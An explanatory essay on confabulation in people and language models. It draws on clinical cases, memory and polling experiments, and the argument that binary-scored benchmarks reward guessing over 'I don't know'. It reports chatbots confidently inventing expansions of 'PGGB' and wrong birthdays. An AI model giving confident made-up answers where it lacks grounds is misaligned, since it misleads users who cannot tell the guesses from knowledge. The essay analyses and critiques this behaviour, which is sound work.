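# Why people and language models give plausible explanations when they do not know

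## What confabulation is, and three ways a system can fail to say "I don't know"

Confabulation means sincerely giving an answer without adequate grounds when "I don't know" would have been the right reply. The answer is usually false, though it can be true by luck. The German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke brought the word into medicine in the early 1900s to describe the false memories of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia that often follows years of heavy drinking (Hirstein 2009, *Introduction*). Psychologists have since found healthy people doing something similar, especially when asked to explain their own choices. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce fluent answers to questions they have no basis for answering. This outward similarity does not show whether the causes have anything in common.

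A one-line question can lead a language model to confabulate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report how three chatbots answered "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", although no word in that name begins with B. All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters. ChatGPT did say that the letters might have several meanings, but it presented its answer as one of the most common.

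The human counterpart is a man called Henry, whose memory failed after damage to his frontal lobes. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes how Henry correctly reported that he had a wife and four children but, when asked how long he had been married, answered "4 months". He had been married for 30 years. To explain how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted, although they were his natural children.

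Henry's details match those of HW, a 61-year-old patient whose interview the psychologist Morris Moscovitch prints at length in *Confabulation*. An earlier version in Moscovitch (1989) dates the conversation to May 1987. HW notices the oddity before anyone challenges him ("Not bad for 4 months!") and laughs. He gets his sons' ages nearly right. When the interviewer says his records show more than 30 years of marriage to the same woman, HW agrees that this is very strange but keeps to his story, adding an earlier wife and a divorce. When the interviewer points out that divorce is awkward for a Catholic, HW replies that the first marriage was invalid.

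Clinicians call HW's claim about the four months a primary confabulation. They call his claim about the adoptions a secondary confabulation, meaning a further claim that protects the first from a challenge. People often describe confabulation as filling gaps, which suits the adoptions because HW needed them to reconcile two beliefs. Moscovitch denies that gap-filling explains the four months, which he takes to have been HW's honest answer to a simple question.

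### The test, and why falsity is the wrong criterion

Bortolotti quotes a test for confabulation from Coltheart and Turner's *Confabulation and delusion*. By this test, a person confabulates if they do not know the answer to a question or have no access to it, answer anyway when they could have said "I don't know", and do not intend to deceive the questioner. The question is usually about why the person did or believes something.

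The test deliberately makes no mention of memory or brain damage. Some writers, including Berlyne, use the term only for cases of amnesia. Coltheart, in *Confabulation and conversation* (2017), argues that it should also cover healthy people, because confabulation comes from a general human drive to find causes. Hirstein describes two schools of thought, with the wider usage becoming more common. That usage already covers patients who deny that they are blind or paralysed, and people whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons have disconnected.

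Coltheart and Turner's test does not mention falsity either, unlike most of the literature. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, lists five published definitions, all of which include falsehood or inaccuracy. Hirstein's counterexample is a Korsakoff's patient who correctly says it is Tuesday when asked what day it is. He got the same question wrong the previous four times, and the way he arrives at an answer has not changed. A definition that requires falsity would have to count the four wrong answers as confabulations and the correct one as knowledge. Bernecker adds a case from McKay and Kinsbourne, in which a patient who has lost access to the facts of his life happens to state his own age correctly.

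Defining confabulation by falsity also includes too much. Someone who sincerely repeats a wrong date from a respectable encyclopaedia has said something false but has not confabulated, because an encyclopaedia is a decent reason to believe a date. A confabulated claim is poorly supported by the evidence, so Bortolotti and Hirstein both prefer "ill-grounded" to "false". Hirstein gives six conditions: the person makes a claim, believes it, and is confident of it; the thought behind it is ill-grounded; the person does not know this; and the person *should* know it. The last condition means that properly working mental checks would have stopped the claim.

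Bernecker thinks ill-groundedness fails too. Some genuine memories lack any justification the person could point to, he argues, and some confabulations have one. He proposes a causal criterion for memory: a real memory depends on an earlier representation of the event, so that a different representation then would have led to a different seeming memory now. In a confabulation that dependence is missing. For memory this is a sharper tool than talk of grounds, but it has no direct application to a question like the one about PGGB, where the person may never have had an earlier representation to depend on. The looser criterion travels further. (A causal requirement does return in one special case, when people explain their own behaviour, because there the thing to be got right is itself a cause.)

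A liar says what he believes to be untrue, whereas a confabulator believes his own story, which is why Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying". A listener may not notice anything wrong. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who was being admitted to neurology, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed some problems in MG as well and sent him along. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

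Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation. Langdon and Turner, in *Delusion and confabulation*, question the usual contrast, in which delusion is a false belief that goes with psychiatric illness and confabulation is a false memory that goes with neurological illness. Moscovitch relies more on how patients treat their claims. Some deluded patients fiercely defend an elaborate system of beliefs, while confabulators mostly keep or drop a story with equal indifference, unless they are already acting on it. For Bernecker, resistance to counterevidence is essential to delusion but optional in confabulation. The two overlap a good deal. Turner and Coltheart (2010), in *Confabulation and delusion*, note that patients often hold both with conviction, act on both, and show little concern about either, and they raise the possibility that a single fault in checking causes both. HW would not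 give up his answer of four months, so a single interview may do little to tell the two apart.

### Language models and calibration

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by choosing a probable token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's numerical parameters until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. Later training uses other signals, such as people's judgements of which of two answers is better, partly to reduce the falsehoods that remain after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates a statistical pressure towards plausible errors even when the training text contains no errors, and that the usual ways of scoring finished models then reward guessing.

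Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much about the weather. If she gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning, she is calibrated, but her forecasts are nearly useless.

Calibration is also different from being willing to abstain. Suppose a system has no information with which to answer Hirstein's question about the day of the week. It is perfectly calibrated if it assigns each day a one-in-seven chance. If it then names a day, it will be wrong about six times in seven, but an answer such as "It is Tuesday" won't show that uncertainty. According to work that Kalai and colleagues cite, pretrained language models show some forms of calibration, so a model's probabilities can reflect real uncertainty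 even when its answer reads like a statement of fact.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

In machine learning, answers like the three about PGGB are usually called "hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods, although they also mention "confabulated acronyms" in passing. Philosophers and some researchers dislike the word because it implies a fault in perception. A person who hallucinates a dog seems to see one and honestly reports the experience. None of the chatbots misperceived anything about PGGB, because the question contained nothing about it except four letters. Critics have also complained that the metaphor gives people false hope that connecting a model to real sources will cure the problem. That complaint is somewhat weaker now, because Kalai and colleagues count retrieval among the effective remedies. In retrieval, a model looks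 things up before answering. They do not claim that this removes the problem.

A less discussed drawback is that "hallucination", as a technical term, covers only falsehoods, so it has the Tuesday problem. If one of the chatbots had guessed the right expansion by chance, its answer would have counted as a success, even if it had no better basis than the wrong answers had.

The rival proposal is "bullshit", in the sense the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it in *On Bullshit* (1988). His main example is a remark by Fania Pascal, a friend of Wittgenstein's, who disgusted him by saying, when she was ill, that she felt like a run-over dog. Pascal did feel bad, so she was not lying. But on Frankfurt's reading, her description was far more specific than anything she knew, and she did not care whether it was right. He considers this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.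 Unlike a liar, who has to think he knows the truth in order to steer people away from it, a bullshitter needs no view on the matter and may even say something true.

The over-specific detail fits the invented stock-exchange fund rather well. Those who extend the word "bullshit" to chatbots argue that a language model basically produces probable text with no concern for truth, and that speech without regard for truth is bullshit. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) write in *Correction*, a notice amending their article "ChatGPT is bullshit", that they are not confident chatbots have any intentions at all.

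The argument therefore depends on soft bullshit, which is open to two objections. First, Frankfurt held that the one essential feature of a bullshitter is that he misrepresents what he is up to, and soft bullshit doesn't require this. (Its defenders can answer that Pascal, Frankfurt's own example, was hardly hiding anything from Wittgenstein.) Second, after pretraining, developers train models partly on whether their answers are correct, so "no concern for truth" describes a pretrained model better than a finished chatbot. And if indifference means only that a device has no concerns of any kind, then a stopped clock is indifferent to the time, and we learn little about chatbots in particular by calling them indifferent.

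"Confabulation" implies that the speaker believes what he says. Hirstein's conditions require both belief and confidence, and whether a language model has either is contested. Coltheart and Turner's test is less demanding. Its condition on intent is only that the speaker does not mean to deceive, which a program with no intentions meets as easily as an honest patient does. By that test, the word applies to the PGGB answers whether or not chatbots have an inner life. But "sincere", applied to a machine, then means only "without intent to deceive". Henry was sincere in a fuller sense, because he was trying to tell the truth about his marriage, which also means that he was not bullshitting.

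### Why "I don't know" may go unsaid

A person may be unable to answer "I don't know" because the answer is not permitted. A multiple-choice form may have no box for it, or an experimenter may insist on a reply. Psychologists call this forced report, as opposed to free report, where people may leave a question unanswered. Hirstein mentions that a powerful way to get false memories from healthy people is to prod them to say something *after* they have admitted to having no memory. These people noticed their ignorance, but the questioner would not accept "I don't know" as an answer.

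A system may also be allowed to say "I don't know" but do worse by saying it than by guessing. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess might score a point. For people, the disadvantage can be social. Bortolotti points out that when someone answers "Why did you choose that?" with "I don't know", the listener may take it to mean that there was no reason for the choice. Giving a plausible reason, even an ill-grounded one, lets the speaker keep seeing herself as a competent person who chooses for good reasons.

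Henry's case looks different from both. His questioner did not rule out "I don't know", and it is hard to see how saying it would have hurt him. He seems not to have noticed that anything was missing. Memory loss alone does not have this effect. Hirstein notes that many patients with damaged memory but intact frontal lobes freely admit that they cannot remember. Even patients who confabulate do not always do so when they cannot remember. Moscovitch observes that their most common error is to give no answer.

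These situations call for different remedies. Adding a "don't know" box helps people whom the form forced to guess, and changing the scoring helps those who guessed for points. Neither helps people who are unaware that they don't know. A prohibition can't explain the PGGB answers, because the question was open-ended and the chatbots were free to decline. Training may have rewarded answering more than declining, or the computation may not have registered that the information was missing, or both may be true. The answers look the same in each case. A prohibition is by far the easiest of these obstacles to study, because an experimenter can impose it on one group of people, lift it for another, and compare what they say.

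## Answering when "I don't know" is not an option

Someone who is allowed to leave a question blank has to judge when a doubtful answer is worth giving. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for pattern-recognition machines that can classify an input or reject it as too uncertain. His rule depends on only two numbers, the chance that the answer is right and the penalty for a wrong one, so it also applies to exam candidates and witnesses.

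### When a blank beats a guess

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a blank scores 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

That beats the 0 points for a blank only if p is greater than

t = L / (1 + L).

The confidence threshold t is zero when errors carry no penalty, as in most tests of language models, so any guess with some chance of success is worth making. If a right answer earns one point, a 1-point penalty for errors raises the threshold to 50%, a 3-point penalty to 75%, and a 10-point penalty to about 91%. On a multiple-choice exam with five options, a quarter-point penalty sets the threshold at 20%, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right, so blind guessing neither gains nor loses points on average.

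An examiner can create the same incentives by giving t points for a blank instead of penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the two schemes are equivalent. If a right answer scores 1, a blank t and an error 0, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L. A student should therefore answer the same questions whether a blank earns three quarters of a point or an error loses three points.

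Suppose a student knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If she has to answer every question, she can expect to get about 70 right and 30 wrong. If she can leave blanks, and can tell perfectly which answers she knows, she can get 60 right and none wrong. Forcing her to answer produces about 10 more right answers, but also about 30 wrong ones that anyone relying on her has no way to tell from the right ones.

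She scores 70 − 30L by answering everything and 60 by leaving the 40 questions blank, so leaving them blank is better when L is more than one third. The formula gives the same result, since a penalty of one third means a threshold of 25%, which is her chance of being right on the questions she doesn't know.

Real students can't perfectly separate the answers they know from their guesses. Suppose the student doubts 6 of the answers she knows and leaves them blank, but feels sure of 12 of her guesses, 3 of which are right. Or suppose her feeling of knowing is unrelated to what she knows, so her 40 blanks are effectively random.

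| What the student does | Right | Wrong | Blank | Share of given answers that are right | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Leaves blanks, perfect monitoring | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 60 |
| Leaves blanks, fair monitoring | 57 | 9 | 34 | 86% | 48 |
| Leaves blanks at random | 42 | 18 | 40 | 70% | 24 |

Leaving questions blank at random lowers her score below what she would have got by guessing throughout. She gives fewer answers, and they are no more reliable than before. Abstaining helps her only to the extent that she can tell which answers to hold back.

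### Free and forced report in memory experiments

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, tested whether people follow something like this rule when they answer from memory. They distinguish quantity, the share of all the questions that a person gets right, from accuracy, the share of the answers given that are right. A witness who names three of the five people at an event, and nobody else, scores 60% for quantity and 100% for accuracy. If she adds a fourth person who wasn't there, her quantity stays at 60% and her accuracy drops to 75%. Under forced report, every question gets an answer, so the two measures are always equal.

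In their model, a person retrieves the best available answer, estimates the chance that it is right, and gives it only if that estimate reaches a threshold. The person sets the threshold according to the rewards and penalties. This works only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property called resolution. Calibration isn't enough, because someone who gives every answer a 50% chance and is right half the time is calibrated but has no way to choose which answers to withhold.

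The model also shows why greater caution sacrifices more correct answers for each gain in accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who is right half the time and perfectly calibrated, with answers spread evenly over eleven confidence levels from 0 to 100%. If this person withholds answers below 50% confidence, accuracy rises from 50% to 75% while quantity falls only from 50% to about 41%, because most of the withheld answers were wrong. Raising the threshold to 90% increases accuracy to 95% but reduces quantity to about 17%, because most of the additional answers withheld were right.

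In their first experiment, the researchers gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students had to produce the answers themselves, and others chose from five options. In the first round they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the test again and could skip questions. Some students gained a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one, while others lost ten shekels for each wrong one.

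Students were much more accurate when they were allowed to skip questions. When an error cost one shekel, students who produced their own answers went from 47% accuracy under forced report to 76%, while their quantity fell from 47% to 38%. Students who chose from five options went from 64% to 84% in accuracy and from 64% to 47% in quantity. They lost more right answers by skipping, presumably because a guess among five options is right fairly often. Only about 1% of the students' answers changed in the second round, so they improved their accuracy by holding answers back rather than by remembering anything new.

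The tenfold penalty made them more careful. After adjustment for a first-round difference between the groups, accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, but quantity fell from 45% to 39%. In earlier experiments, Koriat and Goldsmith had tried a harsher rule, under which students lost all their winnings for a single wrong answer. A quarter of those students gave no wrong answers.

The formula gives a threshold of 50% for the one-shekel penalty and 91% for the ten-shekel penalty. The researchers estimated each student's actual threshold from the pattern of skipped questions and got averages of 61% and 84%. Students thus set a higher threshold when the penalty was larger, but the difference was smaller than the formula implies. Those who produced their own answers under the one-shekel penalty averaged exactly 50%. A simple cut-off on confidence accounted for 92% of decisions to answer or skip, so the model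 describes these students fairly well.

The second experiment tested what happens when confidence is a bad guide to accuracy. Thirty students answered 90 questions, including 30 that tend to bring a wrong answer to mind. For example, many people confidently say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they may say that Mozart or Beethoven, rather than Schubert, composed the "Unfinished Symphony". Another 30 questions were ordinary, and the last 30 were so hard that they seldom brought any answer to mind. The penalty for an error again equaled the reward for a right answer.

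On the deceptive questions, students rated their answers 32% likely to be right on average, but only 12% were right. They still used their confidence to decide which answers to give, with about the same threshold as on the ordinary questions. The deceptive questions were also harder, which alone could have explained a low score. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore made a comparison set of ordinary and very hard questions on which forced-report scores were almost the same as on the deceptive ones.

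| Questions | Forced report: share right | Free report: accuracy | Free report: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% | 75% | 22% |
| Deceptive | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Mixed set, as hard as the deceptive one | 11% | 63% | 9% |

The students knew about equally little in the last two rows. On the mixed set, they were more than five times as accurate when they could skip questions as when they had to answer them all, because they could tell when they didn't know the answer. On the deceptive questions, being allowed to skip hardly helped, because they couldn't tell when they should. They got 79% of the deceptive questions they chose to answer wrong, so they would have done better to skip them all.

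How much a "don't know" option helps depends on the person as well as the question. Sahakyan and Kelley (2003), in *Memory, monitoring, and control in the attainment of memory accuracy*, compared young and older adults on a memory test. Both groups became more accurate when they could withhold answers, but the older adults lost more right answers in the process. The researchers traced this difference to monitoring, which is how well people judge whether their own answers are right.

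### Opinions about a law that did not exist

Students in these experiments knew exactly what the penalty for an error would be. Opinion polls have no such penalty, but the interviewer may never mention that it is fine to have no view. In work published in 1980, George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked people about repealing the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which the researchers had made up. One third of the respondents gave a firm opinion for or against, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice about a magazine article that retells the story. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions" and took them as a sign of social pressure in polling.

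In a version with a filter, the interviewer explicitly offered "no opinion" before asking about the act, and the share of people giving an opinion fell to around one in ten. Other researchers of the time saw a similar drop when they used a filter in questions about real bills, on monetary control and agricultural trade, that hardly anyone could have heard of.

Even the version without a filter was not strictly forced report, since two thirds of the respondents gave no firm opinion. But they had to volunteer that they didn't know, whereas the filter had the interviewer ask whether they had an opinion. The filter removed about seven in ten of the pseudo-opinions, so most of the people who would have given one could evidently tell that they had no opinion when asked.

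### Children and questions without an answer

Children are in a weaker position than poll respondents because the person asking is usually an adult who seems to know the answer. Hughes and Grieve reported in 1980 that young children try to answer questions that make no sense. *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001) says this result suggested that children do not ask what such a question means or show any uncertainty about it.

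Later experiments made the finding much less alarming. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, put sensible and nonsensical questions to children aged 5 to 8. Half of each kind were closed (yes-or-no) questions and half were open. The children tried to answer three quarters of the nonsensical closed questions but only a small proportion of the nonsensical open ones. One of the open questions, Waterman (2024) recalls in *From the archive*, was "What do feet have for breakfast?" Children were much more likely to reply that questions like this were silly, or that they didn't understand them.

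All the closed nonsense questions in that experiment asked the children to compare two things, like the jumper and the tree, so the comparison might have led them to try to answer. A second experiment ruled this out by including closed questions without comparisons, which the children also tried to answer.

Three weeks after the first experiment, the researchers asked the same children to sort the questions into sensible and silly ones, and the children were nearly always right. So they could recognise nonsense, at least when an adult asked them to look for it. They had probably recognised it during the original interview too, since they did well on the open questions, but the sorting task doesn't prove this.

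Real interviews rarely include nonsensical questions, but more often include sensible ones about something the child never saw or heard. In *Interviewing children and adults* (2001), Waterman, Blades and Spencer told two short stories to 128 children aged 5 to 9 and to 23 adults, then asked about details that the stories had included and details that they had left out. Both groups did very well on the included details. When a question about a missing detail began with a word like "what" or "who", most children and adults correctly said that they didn't know. When it called for a yes or a no, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults picked one. That is only about five adults, so the result shows that adults do this too but is a poor guide to how often.

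Yes–no questions are common in high-stakes interviews with young children. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes–no questions concerning actions* cites a review by McGough and Warren (1994), who found that 64% of the questions child protection workers asked young children were yes–no questions. Davies, Westcott and Horan (2000) found that about 40% of the questions police investigators asked children aged 4 to 7 were closed.

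Repeating an unanswerable question makes a wrong answer more likely. In *The effect of question repetition within interviews on young children's eyewitness recall* (2006), 136 children aged 5, 7 and 9 watched a 15-minute live presentation and answered 20 questions about it a week later. The interviewer then asked the questions twice more. With each repetition, the children became less accurate on the unanswerable questions, and they were more likely to change their answers to these than to the answerable ones. A child may reasonably conclude that an adult who asks again didn't like the first reply. If that reply was "I don't know", the child can only give a different answer by guessing, and a guess that an interviewer forces someone to make can later become a false memory.

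### Were they guessing what the questioner meant?

These people may have been more sensible than they appear in the experiments, because they may have been answering a reasonable interpretation of the question. People usually mean something by the questions they ask. If a pollster asks about an act you have never heard of, you can guess from its name what it is probably about and give your view of that. A child who hears an odd question from a serious adult can also guess what the adult means and answer that.

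Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that people answering survey questions about fictitious issues look for the likely meaning of the question, then answer it based on their party loyalties and the political arguments of the day, rather than at random. Someone who distrusts the government and opposes the nonexistent Public Affairs Act has told the pollster something true about their attitude to government. A pollster who reports this as public opposition to the act will mislead readers, but the respondent has done little wrong.

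Still, a guess at the meaning explains which opinion a person gives better than it explains why they give one at all. Respondents who had worked out a meaning they cared about should have kept their opinion when the interviewer offered them "no opinion", but most of them dropped it. Sturgis and Smith's results also suggest that pressure plays a part. People with more interest in politics were more likely to give a pseudo-opinion, and this effect was larger when the survey asked about their interest before it asked about the invented issue. Telling an interviewer that you follow politics makes it more awkward to admit, a moment later, that you have never heard of an act, though it gives you no clue about what the act contains.

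Political knowledge had the opposite effect to interest, though a weaker one. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to give a pseudo-opinion. On real issues, people who know more usually express more opinions. In a 1990 study in *The psychology of public opinion*, Krosnick and Milburn found that Americans with more formal education expressed more opinions about government policy. If pseudo-opinions came mainly from skilful interpretation, well-informed people should have produced more of them. Knowledge seems to help people notice that they have never heard of what they are being asked about.

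The children's results are similarly mixed. In *Indicating when you do not know the answer* (2004), Waterman, Blades and Spencer staged an event for 149 children aged 5 to 9. The woman who later interviewed them had been in the room for some children and absent for others. Children were more likely to say "don't know" to an unanswerable question when she had been absent. This fits the idea that children reason about the person asking. A child may think there must be an answer if the adult saw everything and presumably has one in mind, while an adult who wasn't there may need to hear that the child doesn't know.

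But the question meant the same thing whether or not the interviewer had seen the event. A child who is asked whether a man in a story had a dog, when the story never mentioned one, understands the question without having to interpret it, but doesn't know the answer. Young children are also not very good at the kind of interpretation this defence credits them with. Beck and colleagues (2007), in *Can children resist making interpretations*, cite earlier work in which young children who heard an ambiguous message did not ask the speaker to clarify it.

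The threshold rule offers a simpler explanation of why children so often guess at yes–no questions. A child who guesses between yes and no may expect to be right about half the time, while one who has to invent a name or a colour will nearly always be wrong. If children feel that a wrong answer is a little embarrassing, but less bad than a right answer is good, then L is between 0 and 1 and the threshold is below 50%. It then makes sense to guess at a yes–no question and to admit ignorance on most of the others. This is a conjecture, because nobody told the children how much an error would count against them. It also fits the unanswerable questions better than the nonsensical ones, for which neither yes nor no is right.

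The children may have answered the nonsensical questions simply because they were polite and "yes" and "no" were the only replies offered. Waterman reports that they generally agreed that jumpers are angrier, but nothing suggests that they believed it. By Coltheart and Turner's test, a person confabulates only if "I don't know" was available as a reply. Nobody had forbidden the children to say it, but many of them may not have realised that they could. Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, found that instructions before the interview led younger children to say it more often when they should, without reducing their correct answers to other questions.

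It is harder to explain why one in ten people gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act even after hearing that they needn't have one. Some may have decided what the act's name meant and given an opinion on that. Others may have felt that they knew the act, just as the students who wrote down Sydney felt that they knew the answer.

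## Why a guess often pays better than an admission of ignorance

People can nearly always say "I don't know" in conversation, but doing so can put them at a disadvantage. The philosopher of language Paul Grice explained part of this disadvantage in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation assume that both sides are cooperating, and he broke this assumption down into maxims. One maxim is to be as informative as the conversation requires. Another is to say nothing that you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.

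A speaker who doesn't know the answer to a question can't fully obey both Grice's maxim to be informative enough and his maxim to say only what the evidence supports. In one of his examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is less than the questioner needs, so the questioner concludes that the other person doesn't know the town. Naming a likely town would also have broken a maxim, but the questioner would have had no way of noticing.

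### A drive to explain

In *Confabulation and conversation*, Coltheart attributes the pressure to explain to the general human drive to find causes. He argues that brain damage gives patients abnormal experiences, which they explain much as anyone would, so their reasoning need not be impaired.

*Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning* (Stammers, 2018) traces this idea to the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who proposed in 2000 that people have a mental system that turns what they perceive into maps of what causes what, much as the visual system turns light on the retina into objects. These maps help a species predict and exploit its surroundings. Finding an explanation also feels good, and Gopnik compares this "aha!" moment to orgasm because in both cases the pleasure keeps animals doing something that helps them survive or reproduce. People get the feeling when they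 *think* they have found the cause, so a wrong explanation can be as satisfying as a right one, while saying "I don't know" doesn't bring that satisfaction.

Experiments with hypnosis support Coltheart's claim that confabulation doesn't require brain damage. In one that Stammers describes, Barnier and colleagues told healthy people under hypnosis that they would see a stranger in the mirror. When they saw their own reflections, they explained that there must be a room behind the glass, or that the experimenters had found someone who looked like them.

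The evidence for a *drive* to explain is weaker. If everyone has a strong urge to explain, it is unclear why so many people resist it, including Moscovitch's confabulating patients, whose most common error was to give no answer. The drive also concerns causes, so it does little to explain why someone names Sydney as the capital of Australia. And in the cases Coltheart discusses, a clinician or an experimenter has usually just asked for an explanation, so it is hard to distinguish an inner urge from a wish to satisfy the questioner.

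Stammers thinks that people want a cause, and that they favour one that fits who they take themselves to be. Her main example is Martha, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who believed she was entertaining guests at home when she was in a care home. Martha offered everyone coffee, couldn't operate the unfamiliar pot, and then concluded that they had all had coffee already. The nurses had in fact served it, but Örulv and Hydén, who spent six months observing the home, judged that Martha had not reached her conclusion from that evidence, since she announced it straight after failing with the pot. Her explanation accounted for the situation and let her go on being a good hostess.

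### Petrocelli's experiments

In 2018, John Petrocelli, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, published two experiments on when people talk without much regard for evidence, which he calls bullshitting. *The results are in from the first study* (Jarrett, 2018) describes both. In the first experiment, 594 online participants (Poynter, 2018) read about a man named Jim who had withdrawn from an election for his city council, then listed up to five possible reasons for his decision.

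Petrocelli varied three things. Half the participants had read 13 facts about Jim beforehand, such as that he liked to be admired. Half heard that they didn't have to give reasons. Half heard that the people scoring their answers knew Jim extremely well. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been concerned with genuine evidence and established knowledge when they wrote their reasons.

People said they bullshitted more when they knew nothing about Jim, when they felt obliged to answer, and when they thought the scorers didn't know him either. Feeling obliged to answer mattered more than what they thought the scorers knew. According to Quartz's *Are you inadvertently encouraging your colleagues to bullshit you?*, people who felt obliged to answer bullshitted only slightly less when they believed the scorers knew Jim. People bullshitted least when they were free to say nothing and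 thought the scorers knew him.

This pattern makes sense if silence has a price of its own. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point and an error costs L, as before, but saying nothing now costs B instead of 0. Answering then pays whenever the chance of being right is greater than

(L − B) / (1 + L).

If the penalty is one point for an error and half a point for silence, the threshold for guessing drops from 50% to 25%. If the penalties are equal, any guess with some chance of success is worth making. A knowledgeable audience raises the penalty for errors, but this doesn't change the decision as long as the penalty for silence is even higher. That may be why the scorers' knowledge made so little difference to people who felt they had to answer.

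Jarrett points out that the measurements are weak because only the participants judged how much they had bullshitted. People who had read nothing about Jim had no evidence to be concerned with, so the rating almost guaranteed an effect of knowledge. The effects of obligation and audience are more informative, but Petrocelli had asked for *possible* reasons, so participants who speculated were doing what he asked.

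The participants could also tell, at least in hindsight, that they had little basis for their reasons. By Hirstein's definition, a confabulator doesn't know this. Petrocelli's experiments are therefore about answers that people can recognise as groundless, while the drive Coltheart proposes is meant to explain answers that people believe.

The second experiment was about accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others (Connolly, 2022, *The Roles of Expert Power and Legitimate Power in Bullshitting Behavior*). Jarrett describes the participants as people recruited online, but Smithsonian Magazine describes them as 234 psychology undergraduates. The participants justified their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some knew nothing about who would read their answers. Others expected the reader to be a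 sociology professor with expertise in these issues who agreed with them, disagreed with them, or had not revealed a position.

Schley (2018), in *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*, reports that people who expected their reader to be a professor with opposing views admitted to the least bullshitting. Those who expected a professor who agreed with them admitted to more, as did those who knew nothing about their reader. A reader whose views were unknown also had a restraining effect. Expertise alone evidently did little, since the friendly professor was just as expert as the hostile one. The prospect of a challenge seems to have restrained people.

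### Tests that score a blank as an error

Most tests of language models make guessing at least as attractive as embarrassment makes it for people, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response when the grader is binary, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They call a grader binary if it gives every response either 1 or 0 and always gives abstentions 0. The test-taker doesn't know which response will earn the point, but at least one must. There are only finitely many plausible responses, and their chances of earning the point add up to at least 1, so at least one has a chance above zero. Its expected score equals that chance, which is higher than the zero expected from abstaining.

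OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. Any date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a test of 1,000 such questions, a model that always guessed would on average get about three right and 997 wrong, and it would rank above a model that always abstained and so got none right and none wrong.

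The proof doesn't cover tests in which "I don't know" is the correct answer. One question in such a test, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. A model that picks either of them gets it wrong.

Tests like that rarely determine how models rank. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations listed on four influential leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of fields; and SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix real software problems. A model that submits a faulty repair on SWE-bench scores the same as one that says it couldn't find a repair.

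The tenth evaluation, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could thus score lower than a reply that contains made-up facts. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct and so further reward bluffing.

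Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy. But calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence in each answer would have a calibration error of zero.

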